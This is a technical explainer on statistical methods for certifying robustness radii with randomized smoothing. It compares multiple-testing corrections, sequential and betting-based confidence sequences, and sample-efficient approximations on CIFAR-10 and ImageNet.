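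For the input with p_A = 0.95, no single sample size suits tests at r = σ, 1.6σ and 1.64σ. At r = σ, a test with 100,000 votes passes if ĉ_A gets at least about 84,500 of them. The expected count is 95,000, and β is below 10⁻⁹⁵⁰ by Hoeffding's inequality. At r = 1.6σ, β is about 0.0001 with the same number of votes, which is reasonable. At r = 1.64σ, β is about 99%, so the test almost always abstains even though p_A supports the radius.

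Voráček argues that it is usually more relevant to choose α and β and let the number of votes depend on the input. With both set to 0.001, Wald's test would need about 120 votes on average to decide whether r = σ can be certified, so nearly all of the 100,000 votes are unnecessary if r = σ is the only radius of interest. The remaining votes are still useful for finding the largest radius, because they raise the typical certified radius to about 1.62σ.

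## Why can every radius not be tested separately?

Finding the largest certified radius by testing each radius on its own noisy copies of the input would take hours per image, and every extra test would add another chance of certifying a radius that p_A does not support. Using the same votes for every radius avoids the extra computation. It also doesn't add chances of error, because the hypotheses for different radii are nested and a single lower confidence bound covers all of them.

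### The cost of 380 tests

A grid from 0.01σ to 3.8σ in steps of 0.01σ contains 380 radii. It ends just below 3.81σ, the largest radius that 100,000 votes can certify at α = 0.001. Testing each radius with 100,000 fresh votes takes 38 million runs of the network per image. At the 110 seconds per ImageNet image that Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019, the 380 tests would take 11.6 hours. The 500 ImageNet images they certified would take 242 days on one graphics card instead of 15 hours. Faster hardware shortens both times, but the separate tests still take 380 times as long.

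Sequential tests would need far fewer votes at most radii, but not at those close to the population radius. In the earlier example, where p_A = 0.95 and the population radius is 1.645σ, the test at 1.64σ alone would still need millions of votes.

Testing every radius separately can also raise the chance of at least one error. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) defines the family-wise error rate as the probability of making at least one false rejection among several tests. Here, a false rejection means certifying an unsupported radius. If 380 independent tests each had an error probability of 0.001, the family-wise error rate would be 1 − 0.999³⁸⁰, or about 32%.

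The simplest remedy is the union bound, also called the Bonferroni correction, which allows each test an error probability of only α/380, about 2.6 in a million. With these stricter tests, the typical gap between the certified radius and the population radius grows from 0.021σ to 0.030σ for the input with p_A = 0.95, and reducing it to 0.021σ again would take 2.2 times as many votes per test. The largest radius that 100,000 unanimous votes can certify falls from 3.81σ to 3.655σ, so no input could pass at the top 15 radii of the grid.

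For this input and grid, the correction is much stronger than necessary. The lowest unsupported radius on the grid is 1.65σ, where an uncorrected test passes only about 6 times in 100,000, and it passes even less often at larger radii. The 32% figure assumes that every test has the full error of 0.001, but only tests just above the population radius come close to that.

A finer grid has more radii in that narrow zone just above the population radius. With steps of 0.0001σ and fresh votes for every radius, the chance that at least one unsupported radius passes rises to about 1.8%, or 18 times α. This chance approaches 1 as the steps shrink towards zero. Splitting α across the tests with a union bound would prevent this, but each test's share would also shrink towards zero.

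Radii form a continuum, so no finite grid contains them all. However, a certificate for one radius also covers every smaller radius, so a grid with steps of 0.01σ loses at most 0.01σ by rounding down. A certificate also remains valid when a smaller radius fails its own test. With separate votes and the union bound, the input with p_A = 0.95 would fail at 1.61σ and pass at 1.62σ about 5% of the time, and the pass would still certify both radii.

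### One set of votes for every radius

The noise added to the input depends on σ but not on r. The radius matters only after the network has run, when the test compares the count k with a critical value. One set of 100,000 votes can therefore be used for all 380 tests, which reduces the time from 11.6 hours to 110 seconds. Cohen and colleagues produced their curves of certified accuracy this way, with only one run of CERTIFY per image.

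Every radius can be tested at the full α because the hypotheses are ordered. Sharing the votes is not enough to justify this. The union bound also holds for tests that share data, and someone who relied on it alone would still divide α by 380.

If the null hypothesis p_A ≤ Φ(r/σ) is true at some radius, it is also true at every larger one, since the threshold rises with r. Statisticians call such hypotheses nested. The proof that they need no correction takes only a few lines:

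1. The test certifies r only if its p-value, T(Φ(r/σ)), is at most α. As before, T(p) is the probability of k or more votes if the top-class probability were p.
2. Suppose the test certifies some r for which the null hypothesis is true, so that p_A ≤ Φ(r/σ).
3. T never decreases as p grows, so T(p_A) ≤ T(Φ(r/σ)) ≤ α.
4. T(p_A) is the p-value for the true probability, and it is at most α with probability at most α.

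A false certificate at any radius therefore requires the same rare event, an unusually high count. This argument doesn't depend on the number of radii, so it covers a continuum of radii as well as a grid.

The user may therefore choose a radius after seeing the votes. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point about choosing a predictive model's settings. If a procedure controls the family-wise error rate, the user may pick any setting that passed, even by looking at the same data. In smoothing, someone who sees a maximum certified radius of 1.62σ may report 1.5σ, 1σ or the whole range up to 1.62σ.

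Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2026) use the same ordering argument in *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values*, for robots that steer by an imperfect model of their own motion. The controller adds a safety margin for the model's errors, and a margin is large enough if the probability that an error exceeds it is low enough. With M candidate margins, each tested at error level δ, the union bound gives a total error probability of at most Mδ. But an error that exceeds a large margin also exceeds every smaller one, so the evidence for the large margin is always at least as strong. Trakas and colleagues use this to prove that the total error probability over all candidates is at most δ.

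They illustrate the result with 1,000 days of simulated stock losses, where the margin is a daily loss that should rarely be exceeded. The smallest certified margin fell from 0.06 on day 98 to 0.022 on day 937, and the 5% error limit covered every certificate issued in that time.

The ordering is essential. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (2021) chooses a threshold from data using a confidence bound that is valid at each threshold separately. This works because the risk changes in only one direction as the threshold moves; otherwise, the method would need a bound that holds at all thresholds at once. *HyPAC* (2026), on dividing annotation work between language models and people, likewise avoids dividing α by the size of its grid because its risk is monotone. The radii of a single input always have this order, but the predictions for different pixels of an image do not,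 because each pixel has its own top-class probability. Certifying many pixels together therefore still requires a correction.

### Searching with fresh votes

Some searches remain valid even if every test uses fresh votes. For example, one can test the radii from smallest to largest, each at the full α, and stop at the first failure. This is called fixed-sequence testing, and Angelopoulos and colleagues trace it to 1991 work on clinical trials.

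The proof uses the smallest unsupported radius on the grid, r*. Every smaller radius on the grid is supported, so the search can't make an error before it reaches r*. The search ends if the test at r* fails, so it can issue a false certificate only if it reaches r* and the test there passes. The probability of this is at most α, because the fresh votes at r* are independent of everything that led the search there. *Early Time Classification with Accumulated Accuracy Gap Control* (2024) gives this proof in general form.

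*Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) applies it to experiments that switch a treatment on and off over time. Each hypothesis is that the effect of past treatment lasts no more than m periods. If that is true for one value of m, it is true for every larger value, so these hypotheses are nested like those for radii.

Each step can use the full α only because the search stops at the first failure. *Graphical approaches for the control of generalised error rates* (2020) states the condition that no further testing is allowed once a test fails to reject its hypothesis. Someone who skipped a failed radius and tried the next one could get several chances to certify an unsupported radius. A downward search with fresh votes has the same problem, because it tests the unsupported radii first and stops at the first radius that passes.

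The order must also be fixed before looking at the votes. A search can save time by starting at σ instead of 0.01σ, but it certifies nothing if the test at σ fails. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a compromise that starts at several points and divides α among them. With 20 starting points, each test would have an allowed error of α/20.

The upward search is slow even without a correction. For the input with p_A = 0.95, it would typically pass at 162 radii and fail at the next, so the whole search would take 16.3 million votes and about five hours on ImageNet.

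Bisection is much faster. It tests the middle radius in the grid, keeps the upper half after a pass or the lower half after a failure, and repeats. Nine rounds are enough to search 380 radii. With 100,000 fresh votes per round, the search takes 16.5 minutes.

Unlike the upward search, bisection can continue after a failure, so it may test several unsupported radii. If any of them passes, the search reports a radius that is too large. Each round therefore adds a chance of error, and a simple correction limits that chance to α/9 in each of the nine rounds. α does not have to be divided among the 380 radii that the search might have visited, because each round uses fresh votes. These keep the round's chance of error within α/9 even though the radius it tests depends on earlier results.

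Bisection on a single set of votes needs no correction to α, because each round only does arithmetic on the same lower bound. Thirty rounds would locate the largest certified radius to within four billionths of σ.

The table compares the four methods on the 0.01σ grid, for an ImageNet image with p_A = 0.95 and 100,000 votes per set:

| Method | Runs of the network | Time | Allowed error per test |
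|---|---|---|---|
| Separate test at every radius | 38 million | 11.6 hours | α/380 |
| Upward search with fresh votes | about 16.3 million | about 5 hours | α |
| Bisection with fresh votes | 900,000 | 16.5 minutes | α/9 |
| Any search on one set of votes | 100,000 | 110 seconds | α |

Drawing fresh votes for each test is also a poor use of computation if the goal is a large radius. Bisection with 900,000 votes bases each decision on 100,000 of them, and its result, before rounding to the grid, is typically about 0.025σ below the population radius. A single bound from all 900,000 votes would give a radius only about 0.007σ below it.

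### Checking the votes too often

A single lower bound covers every radius, but only if the number of votes n is chosen without looking at the results. Someone who watches the votes come in and stops when the bound looks good enough gets many chances to be misled by a lucky run.

To see how the error grows, suppose p_A is just below 0.8413, so the population radius is just below σ, and someone wants to certify σ at α = 0.001. A test with exactly 40 votes passes only if all of them go to ĉ_A. If one vote goes to another class, the person could keep sampling until there are 54 votes, the smallest number at which the fixed-n test allows one such vote. The test first allows two at 67 votes and three at 78. Checking after every vote gives the same result as checking at these four points, because the number of votes allowed for other classes doesn't increase in between.

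| Votes so far | Other votes tolerated | Error if this were the only check | Chance of a false certificate so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |
| 54 | 1 | 0.0010 | 0.0017 |
| 67 | 2 | 0.0009 | 0.0021 |
| 78 | 3 | 0.0009 | 0.0025 |

Each check is valid on its own, but after 78 votes the chance of a false certificate is two and a half times α. This chance grows more slowly than the number of checks because the checks share most of their votes. However, if the person never stops checking, it approaches 1 as p_A approaches the threshold. This follows from the law of the iterated logarithm, which describes how far a running average strays from its mean over endless observations. Voráček uses the same law to show how much wider a bound must be to hold after every vote.

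If a procedure certifies an input only after taking 100,000 votes, stopping early to abstain on some inputs can only reduce the number of false certificates. The error increases only when checking the votes early can lead to a certificate.

Drawing new votes after a failed test and using the whole of α again has a similar effect. Suppose someone runs CERTIFY ten times on the same image, each time with 100,000 new votes, and keeps the largest radius. Each bound exceeds p_A with a probability of about 0.001, so the chance that the largest one does is about 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or 1%. For the input with p_A = 0.95, keeping the largest radius typically raises the certified radius from 1.624σ to 1.634σ. Computing one bound from a million votes, if planned from the start, would take the same computation and typically give a radius of 1.638σ, with an error probability of only 0.1%.

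New attempts are valid if all attempts share the allowed error α. Two planned attempts could each use α/2. If the number of attempts is unknown, their shares can shrink fast enough that even an endless series adds up to no more than α. Trakas and colleagues need such a schedule because they start new tests at regular intervals, as a robot's surroundings change and old certificates stop applying. The first test gets about 49% of the allowed error, the second 13% and the third 6%. Each test covers all candidate margins at once, so the schedule divides the error only among the tests.

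## How do adaptive procedures decide one radius with few samples?

An adaptive procedure checks the votes as they come in and stops once there is enough evidence that p_A is above or below the radius threshold. On CIFAR-10, such procedures have averaged about 500 to 19,000 votes per image to decide a given radius, instead of the usual 100,000. The simplest one, CertifyAdp, divides the allowed error α among four planned checks. Confidence sequences instead provide a bound that holds after every vote, however many there are.

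The computation that sampling requires is still the main obstacle to using randomized smoothing. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) consider even 2,000 runs of the network per input too much computation for many deployments. They also note that although researchers commonly present certificates as radii, certifying a point ultimately means comparing against a predefined radius. Adaptive sampling reduces the number of runs needed to make that yes-or-no decision.

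### CertifyAdp

CertifyAdp is a staged version of CERTIFY, from *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*. It takes the radius r as an extra input and picks ĉ_A from a pilot sample of 100 votes, as before. It then goes through up to four stages, with 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000 votes. Each stage has the same steps:

1. Run the base classifier on fresh noisy copies and count the votes for ĉ_A.
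2. Compute a lower confidence bound L with allowed error α/4. If σΦ⁻¹(L) is at least r, certify r and stop.
3. Compute an upper confidence bound U with allowed error β/3. If σΦ⁻¹(U) is below r, abstain and stop.
4. Otherwise, go on to the next stage, or abstain if this was the last one.

Any of the four lower bounds can produce a false certificate. Each fails with probability at most α/4, so by the union bound the total error probability is at most α. Errors in the upper bounds don't count toward α, because wrongly giving up cannot produce a certificate. β is split among only the first three stages, because the fourth needs no upper bound. If the procedure does not certify there, it abstains anyway.

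When r = σ, the radius threshold is 0.841. With α and β both set to 0.001, CertifyAdp certifies the input in the first stage if ĉ_A gets at least 96 of the 100 votes, and stops without certifying it if ĉ_A gets 70 or fewer. A count between these leads to the second stage, where 881 of 1,000 votes are enough to certify. An input with p_A = 0.95 passes the first stage about 44% of the time and almost always passes the second. It therefore needs about 660 votes on average after the pilot sample, compared with Wald's lower limit of about 120.

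Dividing α by four raises the first-stage requirement from 95 votes to 96. This one-vote difference matters because an input that falls short moves on to a stage ten times as large. The input with p_A = 0.95 gets at least 95 votes about 62% of the time, so if 95 were enough in the first stage, the average number of votes drawn would drop from 660 to about 480.

The last stage uses 120,000 votes, rather than 100,000, to make up for the correction. When all n votes agree, the bound is (α/4)^(1/n), so CertifyAdp needs about 20% more votes to match the bound that CERTIFY gets from 100,000. CertifyAdp can therefore certify practically the same largest radius as CERTIFY. An input that goes through all four stages uses 131,100 votes, 31% more than CERTIFY.

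Each stage also uses only its own votes. The union bound would still hold if the stages pooled their votes, but pooling would gain little because the first three stages together have 11,100 votes, less than a tenth as many as the fourth.

### Savings on CIFAR-10

Horváth and colleagues tested the procedure on 500 CIFAR-10 images. The results below are for single networks at σ = 0.25. "Gaussian" means ordinary training on noisy images, while "Consistency" training also penalises a network for giving different answers on noisy copies of the same image. The average number of votes is calculated from the share of images decided at each stage and includes the pilot sample.

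| Radius | Training | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Average votes | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Gaussian | 75.4% | 16.0% | 5.6% | 3.0% | 4,900 | 20-fold |
| 0.25 | Consistency | 84.8% | 10.8% | 2.6% | 1.8% | 2,950 | 34-fold |
| 0.75 | Gaussian | 48.8% | 11.6% | 29.4% | 10.2% | 16,900 | 5.9-fold |
| 0.75 | Consistency | 32.4% | 8.2% | 49.4% | 10.0% | 18,800 | 5.3-fold |

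In the first row, the 3% of images that reach the last stage account for about 80% of all votes, so a faster first stage would hardly change the average. Adding smaller stages did help, however. With only two stages, of 1,000 and 110,000 votes, the reduction at r = 0.25 was 10-fold. Adding a middle stage of 10,000 votes and slightly enlarging the last stage raised it to 17-fold, and adding a first stage of 100 votes raised it to 20-fold. The certified accuracy was 60.0% in all three cases.

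The largest reduction, 55-fold at r = 0.25, is for an ensemble that averages the outputs of ten networks. Averaging makes the answers on noisy copies more consistent, so more images are far from the threshold. Certification time fell further, by 67-fold, because the ensemble skips five of its networks when the five most accurate ones agree on a noisy copy. The 55-fold figure is relative to the same ensemble under CERTIFY. Each vote still takes five to ten runs of a network, so the reduction relative to one network under CERTIFY is much smaller.

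The gain shrinks at r = 0.75 because this radius is 3σ, where the threshold is 0.99865. At error α/4, certifying it takes about 6,140 unanimous votes, compared with 49 at r = σ. The first two stages can therefore reject an image but not certify it. Every image that passes needs at least 11,100 votes, and it passes in the third stage only if at most two of that stage's 10,000 votes go to other classes.

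CertifyAdp still needs few samples to give up at r = 3σ. If ĉ_A gets 96 of the first 100 votes, the procedure abandons that radius, although the same 96 votes would certify r = σ. Certifying r = 3σ takes more samples than abandoning it, which explains why Consistency training gave the larger saving at r = 0.25 but the smaller one at r = 0.75. The training raised certified accuracy at r = 0.75 from 30.2% to 46.4%, so more images had to go through the third stage, which uses many samples.

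### Bounds that hold after every vote

CertifyAdp checks the votes at only four points and cannot validly continue after the last. A confidence sequence, which gives an interval after every vote, removes both restrictions. With probability at least 1 − α, all the intervals contain p_A, so sampling can stop after any vote, for any reason, without weakening the guarantee. Earlier limits still apply if a later interval is wider, so the lower bound never falls and the upper bound never rises.

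Voráček gives two constructions. The first computes an ordinary confidence interval at selected times and divides α among them. Computing one after every vote would be wasteful, because the shares would have to shrink quickly to add up to no more than α over an endless series. If the share at vote t is α/(t(t + 1)), for example, the share at vote 131,072 is α divided by about 17 billion, and the interval is about 2.4 times as wide as one from a single planned sample of that size.

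Voráček instead computes a new interval only when the number of votes doubles. At t = 2ᵏ votes, the share is α/(k(k + 1)), which gives α/2 at two votes, α/6 at four and α/12 at eight. These shares add up to α. At 131,072 = 2¹⁷ votes, the share is α/306 and the interval is only about 1.5 times as wide as the planned one. Between doublings, the procedure keeps using the last interval. That interval may use only about half of the votes so far, which makes it at most about √2 times as wide as one that uses them all.

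The width after t votes is then at most proportional to

√((ln(1/α) + ln ln t)/t).

For a single planned sample, the corresponding expression is √(ln(1/α)/t). Unlimited checking adds the term ln ln t, which is about 2.4 at 100,000 votes. By the law of the iterated logarithm, no confidence sequence can shrink faster than the rate that includes this term.

Doubling the sample between checks is convenient for the proof but too coarse in practice, because an input that just misses at 1,024 votes isn't checked again until 2,048. In the experiments, Voráček increased the sample by only 10% between checks and allotted the kth check an error probability of 5α/((k + 4)(k + 5)). This schedule has about 120 checks by 100,000 votes.

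Voráček also objects that splitting α evenly hurts CertifyAdp at small sample sizes. This is true with many stages, but with four, each stage gets α/4, while the doubling schedule allows only α/56 at 128 votes. The confidence sequence saves votes mainly by checking more often. CertifyAdp's error guarantee is proven, so the objection that it is only a heuristic applies just to its choice of stages.

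### Betting against every possible p_A

In the second construction, an imaginary gambler bets on whether the next noisy copy will get a vote for ĉ_A. For a candidate value p of the top-class probability, the game pays 1/p times the stake on a vote for ĉ_A and 1/(1 − p) times the stake on any other vote. If p is the true probability, these odds are fair, and no strategy makes money on average. If p is wrong, a good strategy makes the gambler's wealth grow exponentially, so large wealth is evidence against p.

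The gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and always bets all of it, a fraction q̂ on ĉ_A and 1 − q̂ on the other classes. A vote for ĉ_A multiplies the wealth by q̂/p, and any other vote multiplies it by (1 − q̂)/(1 − p). If the true probability is p, the expected factor is

p · q̂/p + (1 − p) · (1 − q̂)/(1 − p) = 1,

whatever q̂ is. A process whose expected next value equals its current value is a martingale, and one whose expected next value is no larger is a supermartingale.

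Ville's inequality turns this into an error guarantee. For a non-negative supermartingale W that starts at W₁ and any a > 0,

P(W ever reaches a) ≤ E[W₁]/a.

Ville's inequality covers all times at once, whereas Markov's gives the same limit for a single time chosen in advance. With a starting wealth of 1 and a = 1/α, the probability that the wealth in the game for the true p_A ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The procedure therefore discards a value p as soon as the wealth in its game reaches 1/α, which is 1,000 for α = 0.001. The remaining values form the confidence sequence. The same α covers both ends of the sequence, because the sequence can miss p_A on either side only if the procedure discards it.

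To bet well, the gambler needs an estimate of p_A. After H votes for ĉ_A out of t, Voráček uses

q̂ = (H + ½)/(t + 1).

The added half keeps the gambler from staking everything on one outcome. Without it, the share H/t would be 0 or 1 after the first vote, and the gambler would go bankrupt when the other outcome occurred. In the game for p = 0.841, the first stake on ĉ_A is 0.5, and a vote for ĉ_A reduces the wealth to 0.59. The next two stakes are 0.75 and 0.83, and after three votes for ĉ_A the wealth is 0.52. From the fourth vote, the stake exceeds 0.841, so each further vote for ĉ_A increases the wealth. If every vote goes to ĉ_A, the wealth passes 1,000 at vote 55 and r = σ is certified, whereas a sample planned in advance would need 40 votes.

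Each p between 0 and 1 has its own game, so there are infinitely many and they can't be played one by one. Checking a grid of values would leave the rest untested. Two properties of the strategy solve this problem.

First, q̂ depends on the votes but not on p, so the gambler places the same bets in every game. After t votes, the logarithm of the wealth in the game for p is

ln W(p) = Q − H ln p − (t − H) ln(1 − p),

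where Q is the sum of the logarithms of the fractions staked on the outcomes that occurred. Q is the same in all games, so the procedure keeps one running total and can compute the wealth for any p when it needs it.

Second, this function is convex in p, because −ln p and −ln(1 − p) are both convex. It is lowest at the observed share, p = H/t, so the values of p with wealth below 1/α form a single interval around H/t. One binary search to the left of H/t finds the lower end, and another to the right finds the upper end. With 95 of 100 votes for ĉ_A, for example, the interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.997.

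When r is fixed, certification does not require the two searches. The wealth depends only on H and t, not on the order of the votes, so one can compute in advance how many votes for ĉ_A are enough at each t. Voráček's method builds a table of these thresholds for up to N votes in at most 2N simple steps. Certifying an image then only requires comparing its vote count with the table.

The width of the betting intervals is at most proportional to

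√((ln(1/α) + ln t)/t).

The betting intervals are eventually wider than those of the first construction because ln t grows faster than ln ln t. At moderate sample sizes, they often do better because they can be updated after every vote and learning p_A takes few extra votes. For the input with p_A = 0.95 at r = σ, the betting test needs roughly 160 votes on average, about 40 more than Wald's test, which is given p_A in advance. CertifyAdp needed 660 votes for the same input.

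### Voráček's sample counts

Voráček compared the procedures on CIFAR-10 with σ = 1 and α = 0.001. The task was to decide whether each image could be certified at a given radius. Training the same network again and repeating the experiment gave a second set of averages:

| Network | Radius | CertifyAdp | Betting | Union bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 1,976 | 531 | 635 |
| First | 1.25 | 3,593 | 2,169 | 2,557 |
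| First | 2 | 4,623 | 2,130 | 2,670 |
| Retrained | 0.5 | 4,150 | 2,206 | 2,665 |
| Retrained | 1.25 | 2,266 | 1,665 | 1,674 |
| Retrained | 2 | 4,760 | 3,932 | 3,717 |

With the first network, betting used between 40% and 73% fewer votes than CertifyAdp. With the retrained network, it used 47% fewer at r = 0.5 but only 17% fewer at r = 2, where the union-bound sequence did slightly better than betting. The reduction also varied widely in a separate experiment with uniform noise, which certifies ℓ1 distance (the sum of the absolute pixel changes). Betting reduced the average from 423 votes to 138 at r = 0.5, but only from 3,823 to 3,007 at r = 1.5.

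Retraining alone raised the betting procedure's average at r = 0.5 from 531 to 2,206 votes, probably because a few images very close to the threshold dominate the average. At r = 0.5σ, even Wald's test needs about 118,000 votes or more for an image whose p_A is within 0.005 of the threshold. In a test set of 500 images, one such image adds over 230 votes to the average. A slightly different network can move a few images closer to or further from the threshold.

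The average number of votes per image has no finite limit if p_A varies smoothly across images and the procedure stops only when it reaches a decision. The number of votes needed grows with the inverse square of the distance between p_A and the threshold, and a few images will always be close enough to outweigh the rest. A working system therefore needs a maximum number of votes, after which it abstains. This maximum doesn't affect the type I error. A lower maximum gives a lower average and more undecided images, so averages from different experiments are only roughly comparable.

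Running time also does not fall in proportion to the number of votes. At r = 0.5 with the first network, betting used 3.7 times fewer votes than CertifyAdp, but the time per image fell only from 0.13 to 0.05 seconds. Graphics cards process noisy copies in batches, which held 100 copies in this experiment, so stopping after 55 votes saves no time if the other 45 copies in the batch are of the same image. Voráček filled each batch with copies of several undecided images, giving priority to those with the fewest votes so far.

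The savings largely disappear when the aim is to measure p_A. In another experiment, Voráček ran the procedures on 500 images until the interval was narrower than a set width, at a two-sided confidence of 99.9%:

| Interval width | Betting | Union bound | CertifyAdp's stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 20,918 | 21,513 | 81,080 |
| 0.02 | 47,215 | 49,198 | 94,900 |
| 0.01 | 199,771 | 197,628 | 768,560 |

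Narrowing the confidence sequence's interval to a width of 0.01 takes about 200,000 votes, while deciding one radius takes a few hundred to a few thousand. With a sample size fixed in advance, about 108,000 votes give the same width at the same confidence, even in the worst case, p_A = 0.5. The confidence sequence needs more votes because it allows sampling to stop at any time. That option helps little in this task because no image gives a narrow interval after only a few votes.

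Intervals for p_A with the same width can give very different precision for the radius. An interval from 0.945 to 0.955 gives a radius range of about 0.1σ, while one from 0.985 to 0.995 gives a range of 0.4σ. Someone who wants the radius to a certain precision can stop sampling when σΦ⁻¹(U) − σΦ⁻¹(L) is small enough. This is as valid as stopping at a fixed width for p_A, because the limits L and U hold after every vote.

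### Changing the radius midway

The hypotheses for different radii are nested, so the lower bound L in a confidence sequence holds for every radius and every stopping time. The user can therefore compute the certified radius σΦ⁻¹(L) after any vote. If an image passes at r = σ after 160 votes and the application turns out to need 1.5σ, the user can continue sampling without allocating more of α. If the votes rule out σ, the same run may still certify 0.5σ.

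For the input with p_A = 0.95, whose population radius is 1.645σ, the betting sequence and a single planned sample give the following radii when the observed share is exactly 0.95:

| Votes | Planned sample | Betting sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.44σ | 1.35σ |
| 10,000 | 1.58σ | 1.54σ |
| 100,000 | 1.62σ | 1.61σ |

The planned sample gives the larger radius in each row, but each of its entries is valid only if that number of votes was fixed in advance. The entries in the betting column are all valid together. By 100,000 votes, the two radii differ by only about 0.01σ.

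CertifyAdp has some of this flexibility too, although it is designed to test one radius. Its four lower bounds hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − α, and each can be used for any radius. If all 100 votes in the first stage go to ĉ_A, the bound certifies a radius of 1.41σ, and the user may report that instead of the σ being tested. The user may also switch to a larger r and continue with the remaining stages. But the radius can only be updated at the end of a stage, and the procedure ends after the fourth.

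A test designed around one radius and one guess about p_A gives up much more. Consider Wald's test for r = σ when the guess is p_A = 0.95. As before, each vote for ĉ_A adds 0.1215 to the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, and any other vote subtracts 1.1547. If p_A is really 0.90, the average change per vote is

0.90 × 0.1215 − 0.10 × 1.1547 ≈ −0.006.

The evidence tends to fall, so the test will probably never certify the image, even though its population radius is 1.28σ. The same happens for any p_A between 0.841 and about 0.905. The test also does poorly at larger radii if the image is more stable than expected. With p_A = 0.99, using the same bets to test other thresholds gives a lower bound that stays close to 0.95 however many votes there are. The certified radius then stops near 1.645σ, although the population radius is 2.33σ.

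The type I error remains at most α in all these cases, but a wrong guess increases the number of votes needed or leaves a supported radius uncertified. Voráček's betting strategy avoids this problem by updating q̂ after each vote, though it uses about 40 extra votes in the earlier example.

### Learning a starting guess for each image

A better starting guess could save some of those extra votes. In *Halt Fast! Early Stopping for Certified Robustness*, Cullen, Montague and Rubinstein (2026) train a small additional model to predict a prior for each image, an initial distribution over the plausible values of p_A. The prior determines the first bets in an e-process, a running measure of evidence that can be checked after any vote without inflating the type I error. The gambler's wealth against a candidate p is an e-process. Voráček's strategy also corresponds to a prior, but the prior is the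 same for all images.

The certificate is valid even if the prediction is wrong. In a fair game, the expected factor by which a bet multiplies the wealth is 1 for any stake chosen before the vote, even one suggested by a neural network. A poor prior only makes the wealth grow more slowly. However, the prior must not depend on the votes it is used to bet on, or the game is no longer fair.

Cullen and colleagues report a 20-fold reduction in samples compared with traditional methods, with similar certification performance. They don't specify in the abstract whether this figure is for testing a fixed radius or for finding the largest one. They describe allocating computation according to "application-specific risk thresholds", which suggests a fixed requirement for each application, but an e-process can be used for both tasks. If the baseline is 100,000 votes, a 20-fold reduction leaves 5,000,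 about what CertifyAdp needed for one network at r = 0.25 in 2021. The same reduction would be much more impressive for finding the largest radius with little loss.

In a CIFAR-10 experiment that assigned computation by risk, the method used about 1,450 samples per image on average. This is within the range of Voráček's averages for fixed radii, though the networks and tasks may differ too much for a direct comparison.

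The prior can account for only part of the saving. For p_A = 0.95 and r = σ, a perfect prior could reduce the average from about 160 votes to Wald's 120. At r = 1.6σ, where learning p_A takes longer, it could reduce the average more, from about 53,000 votes to 30,200. The rest of any reduction from 100,000 votes comes from stopping early, which Voráček's procedures do without a learned prior.

### Replacing most of the votes with a calibrated proxy

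Zargarbashi and colleagues reduce the computation further by weakening the guarantee. They replace the vote with a proxy that takes little computation, such as a rule that approves an input if the network's confidence on one noisy copy exceeds a cutoff. They set the cutoff on a separate set of unlabelled images so that, on average over future inputs, the proxy approves at most a share α whose prediction a perturbation has changed. This limits how often the system errs across many inputs but gives no guarantee for a particular image. In one version, the system runs the full certificate only on inputs that the proxy rejects. On ImageNet, this reduced the average number of network runs for certification from 1,950 to 779.

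That comparison uses a fixed number of votes for every input. Its radius was r = 0.14 with σ = 0.5, which puts the radius threshold at only about 0.61. With α = 0.05, Voráček's betting test would certify r after ten unanimous votes. Early stopping could therefore avoid nearly all of the 1,950 runs for clearly stable inputs and still give each image its own guarantee.

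## How cheaply can the largest radius be approximated?

Cutting the votes from 100,000 to 1,000 makes certification about a hundred times faster and still gives a valid radius for each input, but the radius is typically 11% smaller for an input with p_A = 0.95 and 35% smaller for one whose votes all agree. Using far fewer than 1,000 network runs per image usually means replacing the votes, for example with a second network that predicts them. The substitutes below need between one and about a hundred runs per image, but none guarantees the radius of each input.

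### Fewer votes for every input

Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024), in *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency*, derive how much of the radius is lost when n is small. They start from the normal approximation to the Clopper–Pearson bound, which gives a typical certified radius of

σΦ⁻¹(p_A − t), with t = z√(p_A(1 − p_A)/n).

For α = 0.001, z is 3.09. They then replace Φ⁻¹ with a simpler formula that Shore published in 1982:

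Φ⁻¹(p) ≈ 5.063 [p^0.135 − (1 − p)^0.135].

At p = 0.95 this gives 1.649 instead of 1.645. When t is small, both powers change almost in proportion to it. Dividing the resulting change in the radius by the population radius gives the fraction lost:

0.135 · (z/√n) · h(p_A), where

h(p) = [p^(−0.365) (1 − p)^0.5 + p^0.5 (1 − p)^(−0.365)] / [p^0.135 − (1 − p)^0.135].

The noise level σ cancels. Seferis and colleagues treat h as a constant, 12.14, for all p_A above 0.8. Every such input then loses the same fraction, 1.64z/√n, and so does the average over a test set. The table compares this prediction with the average radii they measured at σ = 0.25:

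| Votes | Predicted loss | Largest possible radius | Average radius, CIFAR-10 | Average radius, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5% | 3.20σ | 0.385 | 0.477 |
| 1,000 | 16% | 2.46σ | 0.319 | 0.333 |
| 100 | 51% | 1.50σ | 0.203 | 0.208 |

Seferis and colleagues report that using 10 or 100 times fewer votes commonly reduces the radius by about 20%, but the loss depends on the starting number. From 100,000 votes, the formula predicts a loss of 4% for a tenfold cut and 15% for a hundredfold cut. From 10,000 votes, it predicts 12% and 48%. Across the seven networks they tested, the measured losses from 10,000 votes were 13–30% for a tenfold cut and 45–56% for a hundredfold cut. The 20% figure is therefore reasonable for a cut to about 1,000 votes, but not to 100.

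The measured losses for a tenfold cut are all above the predicted 12%, probably because h is not constant. Seferis and colleagues set a factor to 1.64, but the exact slope of the radius formula gives 1.28 at p_A = 0.95, 1.60 at 0.99 and 3.04 at 0.999. Their histograms show that most test images have p_A close to 1, where using 1.64 underestimates the loss.

The normal approximation is also inaccurate when very few votes go to other classes. With p_A = 0.999 and 100 votes, it gives a typical radius of 2.30σ, although 100 votes can certify at most 1.50σ.

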